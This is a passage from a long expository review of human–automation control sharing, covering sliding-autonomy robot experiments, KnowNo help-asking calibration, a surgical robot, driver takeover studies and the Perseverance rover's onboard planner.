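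The researchers then gave the fast program one piece of human advice, the point where the hour should end, and took the best of three tries. This scored above 98 per cent on both searches, and few participants did better. The researchers appear to have made these tries themselves, so a beginner might not choose such good points. Still, that one decision helped a great deal. Nearly nine in ten participants gave more than one instruction when they used sliding autonomy, but the further decisions seem to have added little or even lowered the score.

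The scoring counted only the likelihoods on the map, which the software also had. It therefore left out what may be the best reason to involve a person, which is that people can act on new information the software lacks. In a real search, someone on the ground might find a glove, and the operator could send the drone there by moving the end point. Lin and Goodrich designed the tool partly for this, but participants in the experiment received no such information.

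Most participants recognised that sliding autonomy performed best, but 69 per cent still preferred the pattern method, which had an undo button that sliding autonomy lacked. Sliding autonomy could also baffle users. If they set an end point in one area, the drone's path might stay mostly in another and reach the requested spot only at the end, because that path scored higher. Some users then used the slider to work against the program. These students gave up performance to keep control, while those with the Lego kits were glad to hand it over. Scheduling the kits was a chore, and people could accept the result without checking it, whereas the students could see the drone's path on the screen and had their own ideas about where it should go.

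### Three robots and a frame

The kit and drone studies tested who should draw up a plan, while Sellner, Heger and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, tested who should handle the steps when some of them fail. They built a small model of an orbital construction site at Carnegie Mellon University. A wheeled robot with cameras watched the work, a crane held each connector still, and a third robot with an arm slotted beams into the connectors to form a square. The order of the steps was fixed in advance, so neither the operator nor the robots did much planning.

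The operator sat facing away from the robots, with a video feed and a computer drawing of the parts. The operator and robots could work in four ways. The robots could do everything themselves. They could ask for help while the operator did something else with the screen off. The operator could watch constantly, answering requests and stepping in at any time. Or the operator could steer the robots throughout.

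Working alone, the robots completed one side of the square in 7.3 minutes on average but succeeded only 75 per cent of the time. Operators steering by hand took 12 to 15 minutes and succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Both mixed arrangements took seven to eight minutes, about as long as the robots alone, and success generally rose with the amount of human involvement. If the four sides fail independently, the robots alone would complete a whole square 32 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for an operator steering them.

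The system gained much of this by dividing single steps between the person and the software. Each step had an action part and a monitoring part, and the person could take one without the other. When the arm pushed a beam into a connector, the software was good at pushing, but its measurements were sometimes too noisy to tell whether the beam had gone in. A person could judge that from the video. When the camera robot lost track of a part, the person had a better idea of where to point the camera, and the software was better at recognising the bar code on the part.

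Letting the robots ask for help didn't always make them more reliable. With one of the operators, they succeeded no more often than when they worked alone. Sellner and colleagues conclude that if the robots miss most of their own failures, a person has to keep watching. But the same operator was a little slower when free to interrupt, perhaps from taking over jobs that the robots did faster, though the difference wasn't significant.

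The evidence is weaker than the 120 recorded runs suggest. Only two operators took part, and both belonged to the project. The researchers had planned to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the outsiders were still three times slower than the experts. The robots failed in 6 of 24 runs when working alone and in 1 of 24 when the operators steered them by hand. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two arrangements were equally reliable. The reported times exclude failed runs, which makes the arrangement that fails most look better than it should. In *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, Heger and Singh (2006) also found that a mixed team came close to the speed of the robots alone and the reliability of direct control, but they belong to the same group, so their result is hardly independent confirmation.

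### Being on call

Operators rated steering the robots by hand as about twice as much work as either mixed arrangement. In a later overview, *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, Simmons, Singh and colleagues say that operators who only answered requests had a much lower workload than those who watched constantly. But in the detailed results, one operator found it easy to be on call and the other found it frustrating.

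Sellner and colleagues think skill may be the reason. The software recorded how long each operator and the robots took on each kind of step, and how often they failed. It then gave the next attempt to whichever it predicted would finish sooner. A skilled operator therefore got more requests, and could be called back almost immediately after returning to other work.

The operator also couldn't effectively refuse a step. If they handed one back, the software repeated its calculation, usually got the same answer, and returned the step to them. It also didn't account for how busy they were, and might ask for help with several steps at once. The researchers list these as faults to fix. The faults show how a machine can decide which steps are difficult even when a person is in charge of all of those steps.

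Someone who has been doing other work also needs time to see what has gone wrong. Sellner and colleagues had 32 people play a video game, then watch a recording of a failed attempt to insert a beam and identify which of seven errors had happened. People answered fastest after a replay of five to ten seconds from one camera plus a computer drawing, and were slower with a still picture or a longer replay. But the most accurate answers came after twenty seconds, with views from extra cameras. A stationary robot can wait for the more accurate answer, unlike a fast-moving car whose driver is taking over.

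In these trials, operators helped a robot by taking full control of it. Simmons and colleagues planned to let operators give a brief correction instead, such as to use a different connector or build the left side first. The robot would then resume work sooner, and the operator would be free to help another team. This would also shift the operator's role from short-term to medium-term planning.

### Asking when two answers look plausible

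Many newer robots plan with a large language model, which turns an instruction such as "clear the table" into a list of steps. These models can be as confident in a wrong step as in a right one, so a robot can't rely on its model's confidence alone to decide when to ask for help. In 2023, Allen Ren, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published KnowNo, the first method for calibrating when such robots ask for help. It uses the model's past performance to set a threshold for asking that has a statistical guarantee.

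First the designers collect a set of *N* example situations and mark the correct next step in each. The language model lists several possible steps for each situation and gives every one a probability. The designers record a score for each example:

*s* = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the correct step).

A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. The designers then choose an acceptable error rate, *ε*, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They take the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and call it *q*. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. It acts if exactly one option is left and otherwise asks a person to choose.

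Suppose the designers have 99 examples and accept an error rate of 10 per cent. They need the 90th lowest score. If that is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

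The guarantee follows from the ranking. If the new situation comes from the same mix as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking with the other 99. So there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it is no higher than the 90th, in which case the correct step is among those the robot kept. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. An overconfident model gets high scores on the examples it gets wrong, so the robot keeps options with lower probabilities and asks more often.

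Longer plans need a stricter test because the risk of an error grows with each step. KnowNo can score a whole plan instead of single steps, using the step where the model gave the correct answer the lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee holds only on average, so the 10 per cent of errors might include every case with a metal bowl. It may not hold at all if the robot moves from the kitchen where its designers collected the examples to a workshop. It also depends on the robot carrying out the chosen step properly and the person giving the right answer.

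The number of examples limits how small the error rate can be. An error rate of one in ten requires at least nine examples, one in a thousand requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer, the position designers need is past the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. This makes the method practical for robots whose mistakes are minor, such as putting a mug on the wrong shelf, but much less practical for robots that could kill somebody.

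The assembly team's software asked the person whenever it expected them to be quicker, but it had no guaranteed limit on errors. In KnowNo, the designers fix the error rate and accept as many questions as that requires. The calculation does not include how long the person takes to answer or what else they are doing. Scerri and colleagues' model weighs errors against waiting.

### A robot that corrects itself

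In 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described SRT-H, a surgical robot with a high-level planner and a low-level controller. The planner uses camera images to issue a short instruction in words, which the controller turns into movements. If a step goes wrong, the planner can issue a correction instead of the next step. The sequencer and skills of 3T divide the work in the same way, but SRT-H learned both parts from demonstrations.

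The researchers tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. The robot completed all 17 steps on each of the eight pig gallbladders in the trial without anyone steering it. It corrected itself about six times per operation, for instance after failing to grasp something on the first try. A person still had to change its instruments.

Those six corrections are as informative as the eight successes, because a robot that followed its plan without checking would presumably have failed often, and one that called a surgeon for each correction would have needed someone close by throughout the operation. Because the planner and controller communicate in words, a surgeon could also read an instruction and replace it without taking over the instruments.

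The robot succeeded in all eight operations, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent. The organs had been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Because every operation was autonomous, we can't tell from the trial whether a surgeon and the robot together would do better than the robot alone.

### What decided the results

Combining a person and a machine helped when the person could make up for a particular weakness in the machine. The fast drone program covered an area well but was poor at choosing which distant area deserved the time, so a single end point from a person helped a lot. The assembly robots could push a beam but couldn't always tell whether it had gone in. In the Lego study, the software had no such weakness, and each decision that people kept made the team slower.

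In both the Lego and the drone studies, people made the broader choices and the software worked out the details. That division produced the best results in one study and slowed the team in the other, so the length of the plan doesn't explain the difference.

People's skill mattered more. The assembly system would have lost its speed advantage if its operators had been three times slower than the experts, and the veterans on aircraft carriers could beat an algorithm because of their years on the deck. The machine's skill matters just as much, and it changes faster. The Lego, drone and assembly experiments used software from between 2006 and 2015, and planning software is much better now. Some of the weaknesses that people made up for in these studies have probably gone, as the slower drone program suggested even then.

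None of the experiments varied the consequences of failure, but the assembly figures suggest how much they could matter. Steering by hand takes about six minutes longer per side than leaving the robots alone, and it prevents a failure on about one side in five. Leaving the robots alone is therefore quicker on average if a failed side takes less than half an hour to fix; otherwise it is better to have a person steer. In the laboratory, someone could pick up a dropped beam and start again. In orbit the beam might be lost, and the same robots should then have much less freedom to act alone, even with the same success rate.

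## Experiments on taking back control at short notice

When an automated car heading for a crashed lorry signals for a takeover, a driver who has been reading has only a few seconds to understand the situation and act. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find this difficult. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but later research on cars has examined the same problems.

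Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner, when the plant is already behaving strangely. Learning what the plant is doing also takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who has to act at once has very little information to act on.

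After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

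Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiments. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Makers of Level 3 cars chose instead to have the car ask the driver to take over.

### Inside a takeover test

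A takeover request is an alert for the driver to take control. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as a collision. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to intervene.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical test. Volunteers at Delft University of Technology did a memory task while a simulated car drove them along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car prompted them to take over, seven seconds (194 metres) before a collision. Each person repeated the test nine times, with different traffic and side tasks.

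Laboratories set up these experiments differently. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers could read a text on a side screen until a picture and a voice signalled them to take over. They then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. The study counted any of these as regaining control, though drivers could push the button without knowing what was happening on the road.

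### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 of these experiments, with 4,556 participants and 520 average take-over times. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The extremes come from very different tasks. In one experiment, people who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds. Drivers who had a 60-second countdown took 19.79 seconds. Takeover time therefore partly measures how soon people think they need to act, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

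Comparisons within experiments give a better idea of what slows drivers down:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

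*Five or fewer experiments.

A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reaches some different conclusions. It links heavier traffic to shorter take-over times and urgent requests to times 37 per cent longer, while Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made people faster. Researchers vary so many things at once that the pooled effects probably depend on which experiments a review includes and how it defines urgency.

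Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment that gave drivers seven seconds to take back control at 120 kilometres an hour. Young drivers having a phone conversation in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If the next lane is full, they have to brake. The car covers 233 metres in seven seconds, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 69 of those metres, so they have to start braking within 4.9 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one in seven would start too late to stop before the obstacle.

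The published averages may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues note that some people never reacted and that the averages leave them out.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Liang and colleagues distinguish two events that researchers have treated as the end of a takeover. The first is physical readiness, such as putting the hands back on the wheel, which is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. The second is the first deliberate control of the car, which experiments usually record when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake more than 10 per cent of the way. This second event is the better measure, but a startled driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees without knowing what is in the next lane.

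Drivers who take over quickly often do it badly. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may not cause the crashes, because people also react fastest in the most dangerous situations. But a carmaker can't show that its system is safe by reporting fast reactions.

Drivers' awareness of the road may also be partly separate from their ability to handle it. In the simulator experiment for *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially with reflexive actions, but another aspect of their state had more influence on how well they then drove. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* criticises earlier research for concentrating on the moment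 of regaining control and neglecting how long drivers need afterwards to steady the car.

### More automation, worse recovery

The same trade-off appears outside cars. More automation gives better results while it works and worse ones when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they defend their group's 2014 meta-analysis.

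The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. A value of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
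|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently results rose or fell, but not by how much, so a small decline at every step would score −1, the same as a large one.

Routine performance and performance after a breakdown differed most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments covering this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers believe that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of what is going on, and so recover better when they have to work alone.

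The −0.90 figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data should guide the design of complex workplaces at all. They then tested the idea on expert operators in a full-scale simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Crews at a simulated nuclear plant used software to work through test procedures, either by hand or at one of three degrees of automation. More automation didn't make crews worse at handling a failure, and their awareness scores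 improved.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck while the support software kept working, and working software might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also object that the study didn't measure routine performance, that eight crews per condition may have been too few, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

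The objection about the valve is strong, but it still leaves the original claim with little support from experienced operators, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the claim's relevance to real workplaces is an open question. For drivers, the more cautious conclusion is that performing well while the automation works is not evidence that they will recover well when it stops.

### Longer warnings

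One remedy is to ask drivers to take over earlier. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds' warning and first acted after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. Those with the longest warning therefore had about 12 seconds left after their first action, compared with about one second for those with the shortest, and the researchers recommended a 15-second warning. In another study, researchers left drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds after they took over, and found that at least 4 were needed to keep collisions below the limit the researchers had chosen.

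Across ten experiments, the recommended warning exceeded the takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. This may be an underestimate. In eight of the ten, the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tried or a longer one, so they had not tested whether people need even more time.

Liang and colleagues expect very long warnings to do harm because drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm. They propose, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that results improve with more warning and then slowly get worse. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15, while another study, which tested warnings of 3 to 60 seconds, found 10 seconds acceptable. Legal rules set minimum transition times for some cars, but these experiments don't support a single warning time.

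A car also can't warn of something it hasn't detected. At 120 kilometres an hour, it must recognise a stationary obstacle from 500 metres away to give a 15-second warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before drifting out of their lanes. Both figures are below the lowest of Zhang's 520 averages.

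### Watching the driver and keeping them involved

Driver monitoring uses cameras and sensors to judge whether the driver is ready to take over. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time from these signals and adding a margin. Sensors on the wheel and pedals directly show whether the driver is physically ready, and the review rates them as widely validated. The review is less clear about eye-tracking cameras, which it calls ready for use in one place and "emerging" in another. Heart rate and similar signals might reveal mental workload, but movement and noise easily distort them.

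Even a perfect prediction doesn't give the driver more time. If a driver on the phone needs nine seconds to take over and the car can detect obstacles only seven seconds ahead, the car has to act before any obstacle appears, by slowing down or requiring the driver to put the phone away. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

Another approach is to require the driver to watch the road throughout, as Level 2 cars do. After allowing for other differences between the experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimate an average takeover time of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 at Level 3 or above. But that advantage depends on drivers watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away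 much more often when the automation was on. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that instruction alone can't easily prevent this. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash was also required to watch the road, but had been looking away from it.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The one-second improvement on a repeat takeover fits her advice. But the repeat usually comes in the same session or a later one in the same experiment, so it is weak evidence of how well people keep a skill they last practised a year ago.

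Extra human involvement can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help worsened the overall result because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Letting the car stop

The machine can also signal for help without depending on a response. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers lay back at 45 degrees and slept when the car allowed it. To wake them, the car raised the seat, sounded a warning and announced that automation would end in 30 seconds. It then came to a standstill. Such a car still needs the driver to continue the journey, but not to prevent an immediate collision.

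How long a car can wait for the driver's answer depends on its speed and braking. In the Delft test, the car is 194 metres from a collision when it sends the request. If the obstacle is stationary, braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes 96 metres, so the car could wait 3.5 seconds for the driver and then stop by itself. Scerri and colleagues' office software used the same kind of strategy. The driver's answer is still useful because the driver might change lanes instead of stopping in fast traffic, where another vehicle could hit the car from behind.

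But a car can only carry out this plan if it has detected the obstacle and its brakes and steering still work. If it doesn't detect the obstacle, it sends no request and doesn't stop.

### When person and machine disagree about control

In most takeover tests, the machine hands over control and the person has to take it. But a person may also want control while the machine is trying to take more of it. *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a powered wheelchair. Sixteen people without motor impairments drove it through doorways, up a ramp and round a moving obstacle while monitoring a tablet for faults.

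The chair had three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, it followed the joystick. At the next, it also blocked commands that would cause a collision. At the highest, it combined commands from the joystick and its own planner in equal parts. It moved up a level after more than three seconds within 65 centimetres of an obstacle, and down a level after more than three seconds beyond 75 centimetres. The driver could request a change at any time, and the driver's request always overrode the chair's.

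Under that rule, the chair could add assistance in a doorway just when the driver wants precise control. Someone lining up carefully with the frame may stay close to it for several seconds, and distance alone doesn't distinguish careful driving from difficulty.

Miller and colleagues recorded 1,044 changes of level, about eleven per trial, and trained software to predict them. The software scored 59.2 per cent using only the driver's joystick signals, compared with 45.9 per cent for chance. It scored 85.4 per cent when it instead used the difference between what the driver and the planner were each trying to do. Adding the joystick signals and the distance to obstacles raised this to 91.9 per cent.

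A growing gap between the two sets of commands is a good sign that control is about to switch, but it doesn't show which set is right. The 1,044 changes include those produced by the chair's own distance rule, and the researchers don't report how many were disputed. People who use powered wheelchairs every day may give quite different joystick signals. Too much assistance could also reduce their independence, so the right to override the chair may matter more to them than a better prediction.

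### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars. Simulator quality made no significant difference to average takeover times, but the highest-quality category grouped real cars with simulators on moving platforms, so the comparison can't isolate takeover times on a road.

Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's 2.72. The drivers may have been trained and watching closely, so ordinary owners may not be as fast. The simulator figures could be too high, because volunteers face no danger and might take their time, or too low, because they know a request is coming, often within a minute.

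Simulator results are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute times. Holding a phone probably slows drivers on a real motorway too, though perhaps not by 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say that their data can't establish a safe time budget or the likelihood of a crash. To establish these, researchers would need long-term records of ordinary owners, including people asked to take over for the first time in months.

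## The operating record of the Mars rovers

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, and nobody can take control of it at short notice. Since then, its operators have recorded what they planned for each sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day) and what the rover did. Some decisions cover the rover's next few metres and others its next several years, and how people and software divide these decisions has changed during the mission.

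### Six levels of decision

*Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of planning done on Earth. Two programs on the rover, the Onboard Planner and AutoNav, handle the shorter-term planning.

| Level | Reach | Who decides | What it hands down | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic process | Years | Project managers and lead scientists | Regions, rough durations, number of samples | Results of finished campaigns |
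| Campaign planning | Months | Scientists and engineers | Route, stops, sampling plan, points for later decisions | Sols used, faults, new findings |
| Campaign implementation | The coming week | Operations team | Outline of the week's activities | Results of the latest plan |
| Tactical plan | The next uplink, often one to three sols | Operations team | Activities, limits and priorities | Record of what the rover did |
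| Onboard Planner | Within that plan | Software | Start times, heating, sleep | Whether each activity finished, failed or ran late |
| AutoNav | The next metres | Software | Steering | Position, wheel slip, obstacles |

The project's leaders decided to spend the first three Earth years inside Jezero crater, which once held a lake. They allowed about a year each for the crater floor, the fan of sediment left by a river, and the crater's margin. They also set a rough number of samples to collect in each area, because the rover carries only 38 tubes for rock and soil.

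Campaign planners then used images from orbit to draw a route and put off some choices until the rover could get a closer look. One plan took it past two possible ways up the fan so that scientists could compare them before committing to a climb.

Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, data from one sol sometimes reach Earth too late for the daily planners to plan a drive for the next. These delays became more common when the team went from planning seven days a week to five. Planners expected them to limit 21 per cent of sols in the first campaign and 38 per cent in the second.

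Engineers gave the rover more authority partly because its operators no longer worked every day, and this made up for some of their absence. At first, the rover had to stay put after a drive until people had seen where it had stopped. Later, it could drive again on the following sols of the same plan.

### One campaign, planned and actual

The first campaign, on the crater floor, took 280 sols instead of the planned 248. Sun and colleagues break down the difference:

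| Use of sols | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 72 | 62 |
| Sampling | 44 | 57 |
| Other science | 19 | 14 |
| Commissioning, software and other engineering | 16 | 17 |
| Faults (planned as spare time) | 23 | 61 |
| Too little data from the previous sol | 51 | 50 |
| Sun between Earth and Mars | 23 | 19 |
| **Total** | **248** | **280** |

The planners expected 151 productive sols and used 150, but only because they overestimated the time needed for driving and underestimated the time needed for sampling by similar amounts. Faults caused all of the mission's overrun. The first attempt at a rock sample left the tube almost empty, and engineers eventually concluded that the rock had crumbled. Later, pebbles jammed the carousel that holds the drill bits, and collecting one pair of samples took 54 sols instead of about 11.

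People then used these results to plan the second campaign, and raised the allowance for faults from 15 to 30 per cent of productive sols. The campaign took 246 sols against a planned 242, excluding 51 sols that the rover spent laying out a backup store of samples. Sampling took 60 sols instead of 31, science unconnected with sampling took 12 instead of 31, and the rover collected nine samples instead of six. The campaign stayed close to the managers' schedule because scientists gave up some planned work to make room for other work.

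The third campaign took 203 sols instead of the planned 237 and collected three samples instead of four. So people planning several months ahead estimated the length of the work fairly well but predicted its content poorly. A machine that only carried out the original plans would have missed much of what people decided to do after seeing the ground up close.

### How the Onboard Planner works

Until October 2023, people also set the rover's timetable. A master sequence of commands determined when each activity started, when the heaters came on and when the rover slept. Because nobody could predict exactly how long an activity would take, planners added spare time and energy to each one. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of the older Curiosity rover which found that activities under-ran their allowances by an average of 28 per cent.

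With the Onboard Planner, people send a set of activities and limits, and the rover works out the timetable:

1. The operators list up to 100 activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, a period in which it may run, and any conditions. For instance, pictures of a new site must follow the drive that reaches it.
2. The software takes the highest-priority activity and finds a time that meets its conditions and leaves enough charge in the battery. It then does the same for the next activity, without reconsidering the first.
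3. It schedules heating, because motors and instruments must be warm before use. Heating takes longer early in the sol, when it is colder, and two neighbouring activities can sometimes share it.
4. It schedules naps, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake.
5. As the sol goes on, a second program starts activities early if the rover is ready, or delays them if a part is still cold or an earlier job is running late.
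6. The software draws up a new schedule when an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time, when the rover wakes, and about once an hour while it is awake.

Scheduling each activity without moving those already placed is quick, which matters on a 133-megahertz processor, but it can miss a better schedule. Suppose the most important activity is an hour of photography, allowed at any time between 10 and 2, and a less important weather measurement must run between 10 and 11. If the software schedules the photography at 10, the measurement no longer fits, although starting the photography at 11 would leave room for both. Operators therefore need to predict how the software will treat their priorities. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* describes ground tools that use the same scheduling method to predict the rover's behaviour and reconstruct it afterwards.

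The operators keep control by setting limits. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the project reassured its scientists that they still decided what each activity contained and when it could happen, and that the software would only choose a time within those limits.

But people now have to state some limits that the old timetable made unnecessary. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) gives the example of a drive that must start by a set time. Under the old system, spare time before the drive protected it if an earlier job ran late. The planner uses up that time, so operators have to set a cut-off for the earlier job or risk losing the drive.

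### Testing it and switching it on

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, began developing the system in 2016 and testing it in October 2021. Rescheduling made testing difficult because a small change in temperature or timing could change the sequence of events, and no team could test every possible sequence. Parjan and Gaines describe how testers divided the software's behaviour into 154 requirements and checked them in 32 groups of tests. They made some activities fail on purpose and ran others past their deadlines to see what would happen to the rest of the plan.

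Most of the testing took place after the rover had been on Mars for more than a year, so the testers could adapt real plans from sols 100 to 600, an advantage that most developers of a new system lack. The testers found and resolved 57 anomalies. Some needed new software, while others needed only a rule telling operators what to avoid. Several of the most serious concerned heating, which often has to start while the rover is asleep.

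Tests on Mars followed between May and July 2023. First the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour, using dummy activities that moved nothing. Next it handled sleep, heating and radio contact, again with dummy activities. Finally it ran a whole sol of real work. More than 150 staff took a training course, and in August the team rehearsed the full process with a nearly identical rover on Earth.

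The planner took over regular operations on 5 October 2023, with limited authority. At first it could move activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. Once operators trusted it, they let it reorder activities, add optional ones and extend drives. For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined the daily planning. Other engineers later took over that role.

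The team never switched on some of the planner's features. Waldram's examples include preferred times for activities, activities that expand to use spare resources, complicated chains of conditions, and optimisation of data storage use. The reasons varied, but in each case the expected benefit didn't justify the work of testing the feature and fitting it into operations. The engineers also rejected a more adaptive way of deciding how soon a new schedule could take effect, because the gain wasn't worth the extra complexity.

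Some equipment also limits the planner's freedom. Switching one arm's heater on and off puts a load on the arm, so operators have to force the rover to stay awake during some work when it would otherwise nap. Waldram says SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, tolerates little flexibility in its heating. Chien nevertheless cites SHERLOC as an example of how the planner improves science, because the rover can start heating later on a warm sol and take the measurement nearer the ideal temperature. These claims can both be true if SHERLOC benefits from small adjustments but not large ones.

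### Two years of schedules

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had drawn up 10,688 schedules, about 28 for each plan that people sent, carried out 11,864 activities and driven the rover 17.4 kilometres. In a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

Operators can mark an activity as optional, so that it runs only if there is time and energy to spare. Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 sols, beginning with sol 1319, found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully. These added about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. But operators choose which activities to make optional, and they often choose weather observations that fit on most days. The high success rate may mean that operators could include more optional activities.

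The planner also saved energy, but in the first weeks about a fifth of the savings went to waste because the battery was already full. To avoid charging the battery past its limit of 99.999 per cent, the planner also kept the rover's computer awake, which used more energy than diverting the surplus would have.

Between October 2023 and early 2025, staff filed 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission, and 25 of them concerned the new system. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed. Staff caught far more of the problems on Earth than on Mars. None of the problems made them go back to fixed timetables, though they did so briefly for planned reasons, such as the weeks when the Sun blocks communication.

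Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also describe a significant fall in idle time. A gain is plausible because the old timetables left so much time unused. Its size is harder to establish because nobody can observe how much Perseverance would have done over the same ground with a fixed timetable.

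A comparison of the years before and after October 2023 would also reflect new terrain, changes to the driving software and a smaller staff. The testers got a better-controlled comparison by simulating plans from an earlier drive with the planner in charge, but a simulation may omit the slipping wheels and jammed pebbles that delayed the real rover.

Most of these figures also come from people who built or introduced the planner, which Chien calls "overwhelmingly successful". They know the system best and report its faults, but an outside team might have measured productivity differently.

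### AutoNav and the next few metres

For a typical drive, human rover planners choose waypoints and mark areas the rover must avoid. AutoNav uses pairs of camera images to map the ground ahead, then steers around obstacles between the waypoints. The rover has a second processor to analyse the images, so it can map the ground while driving.

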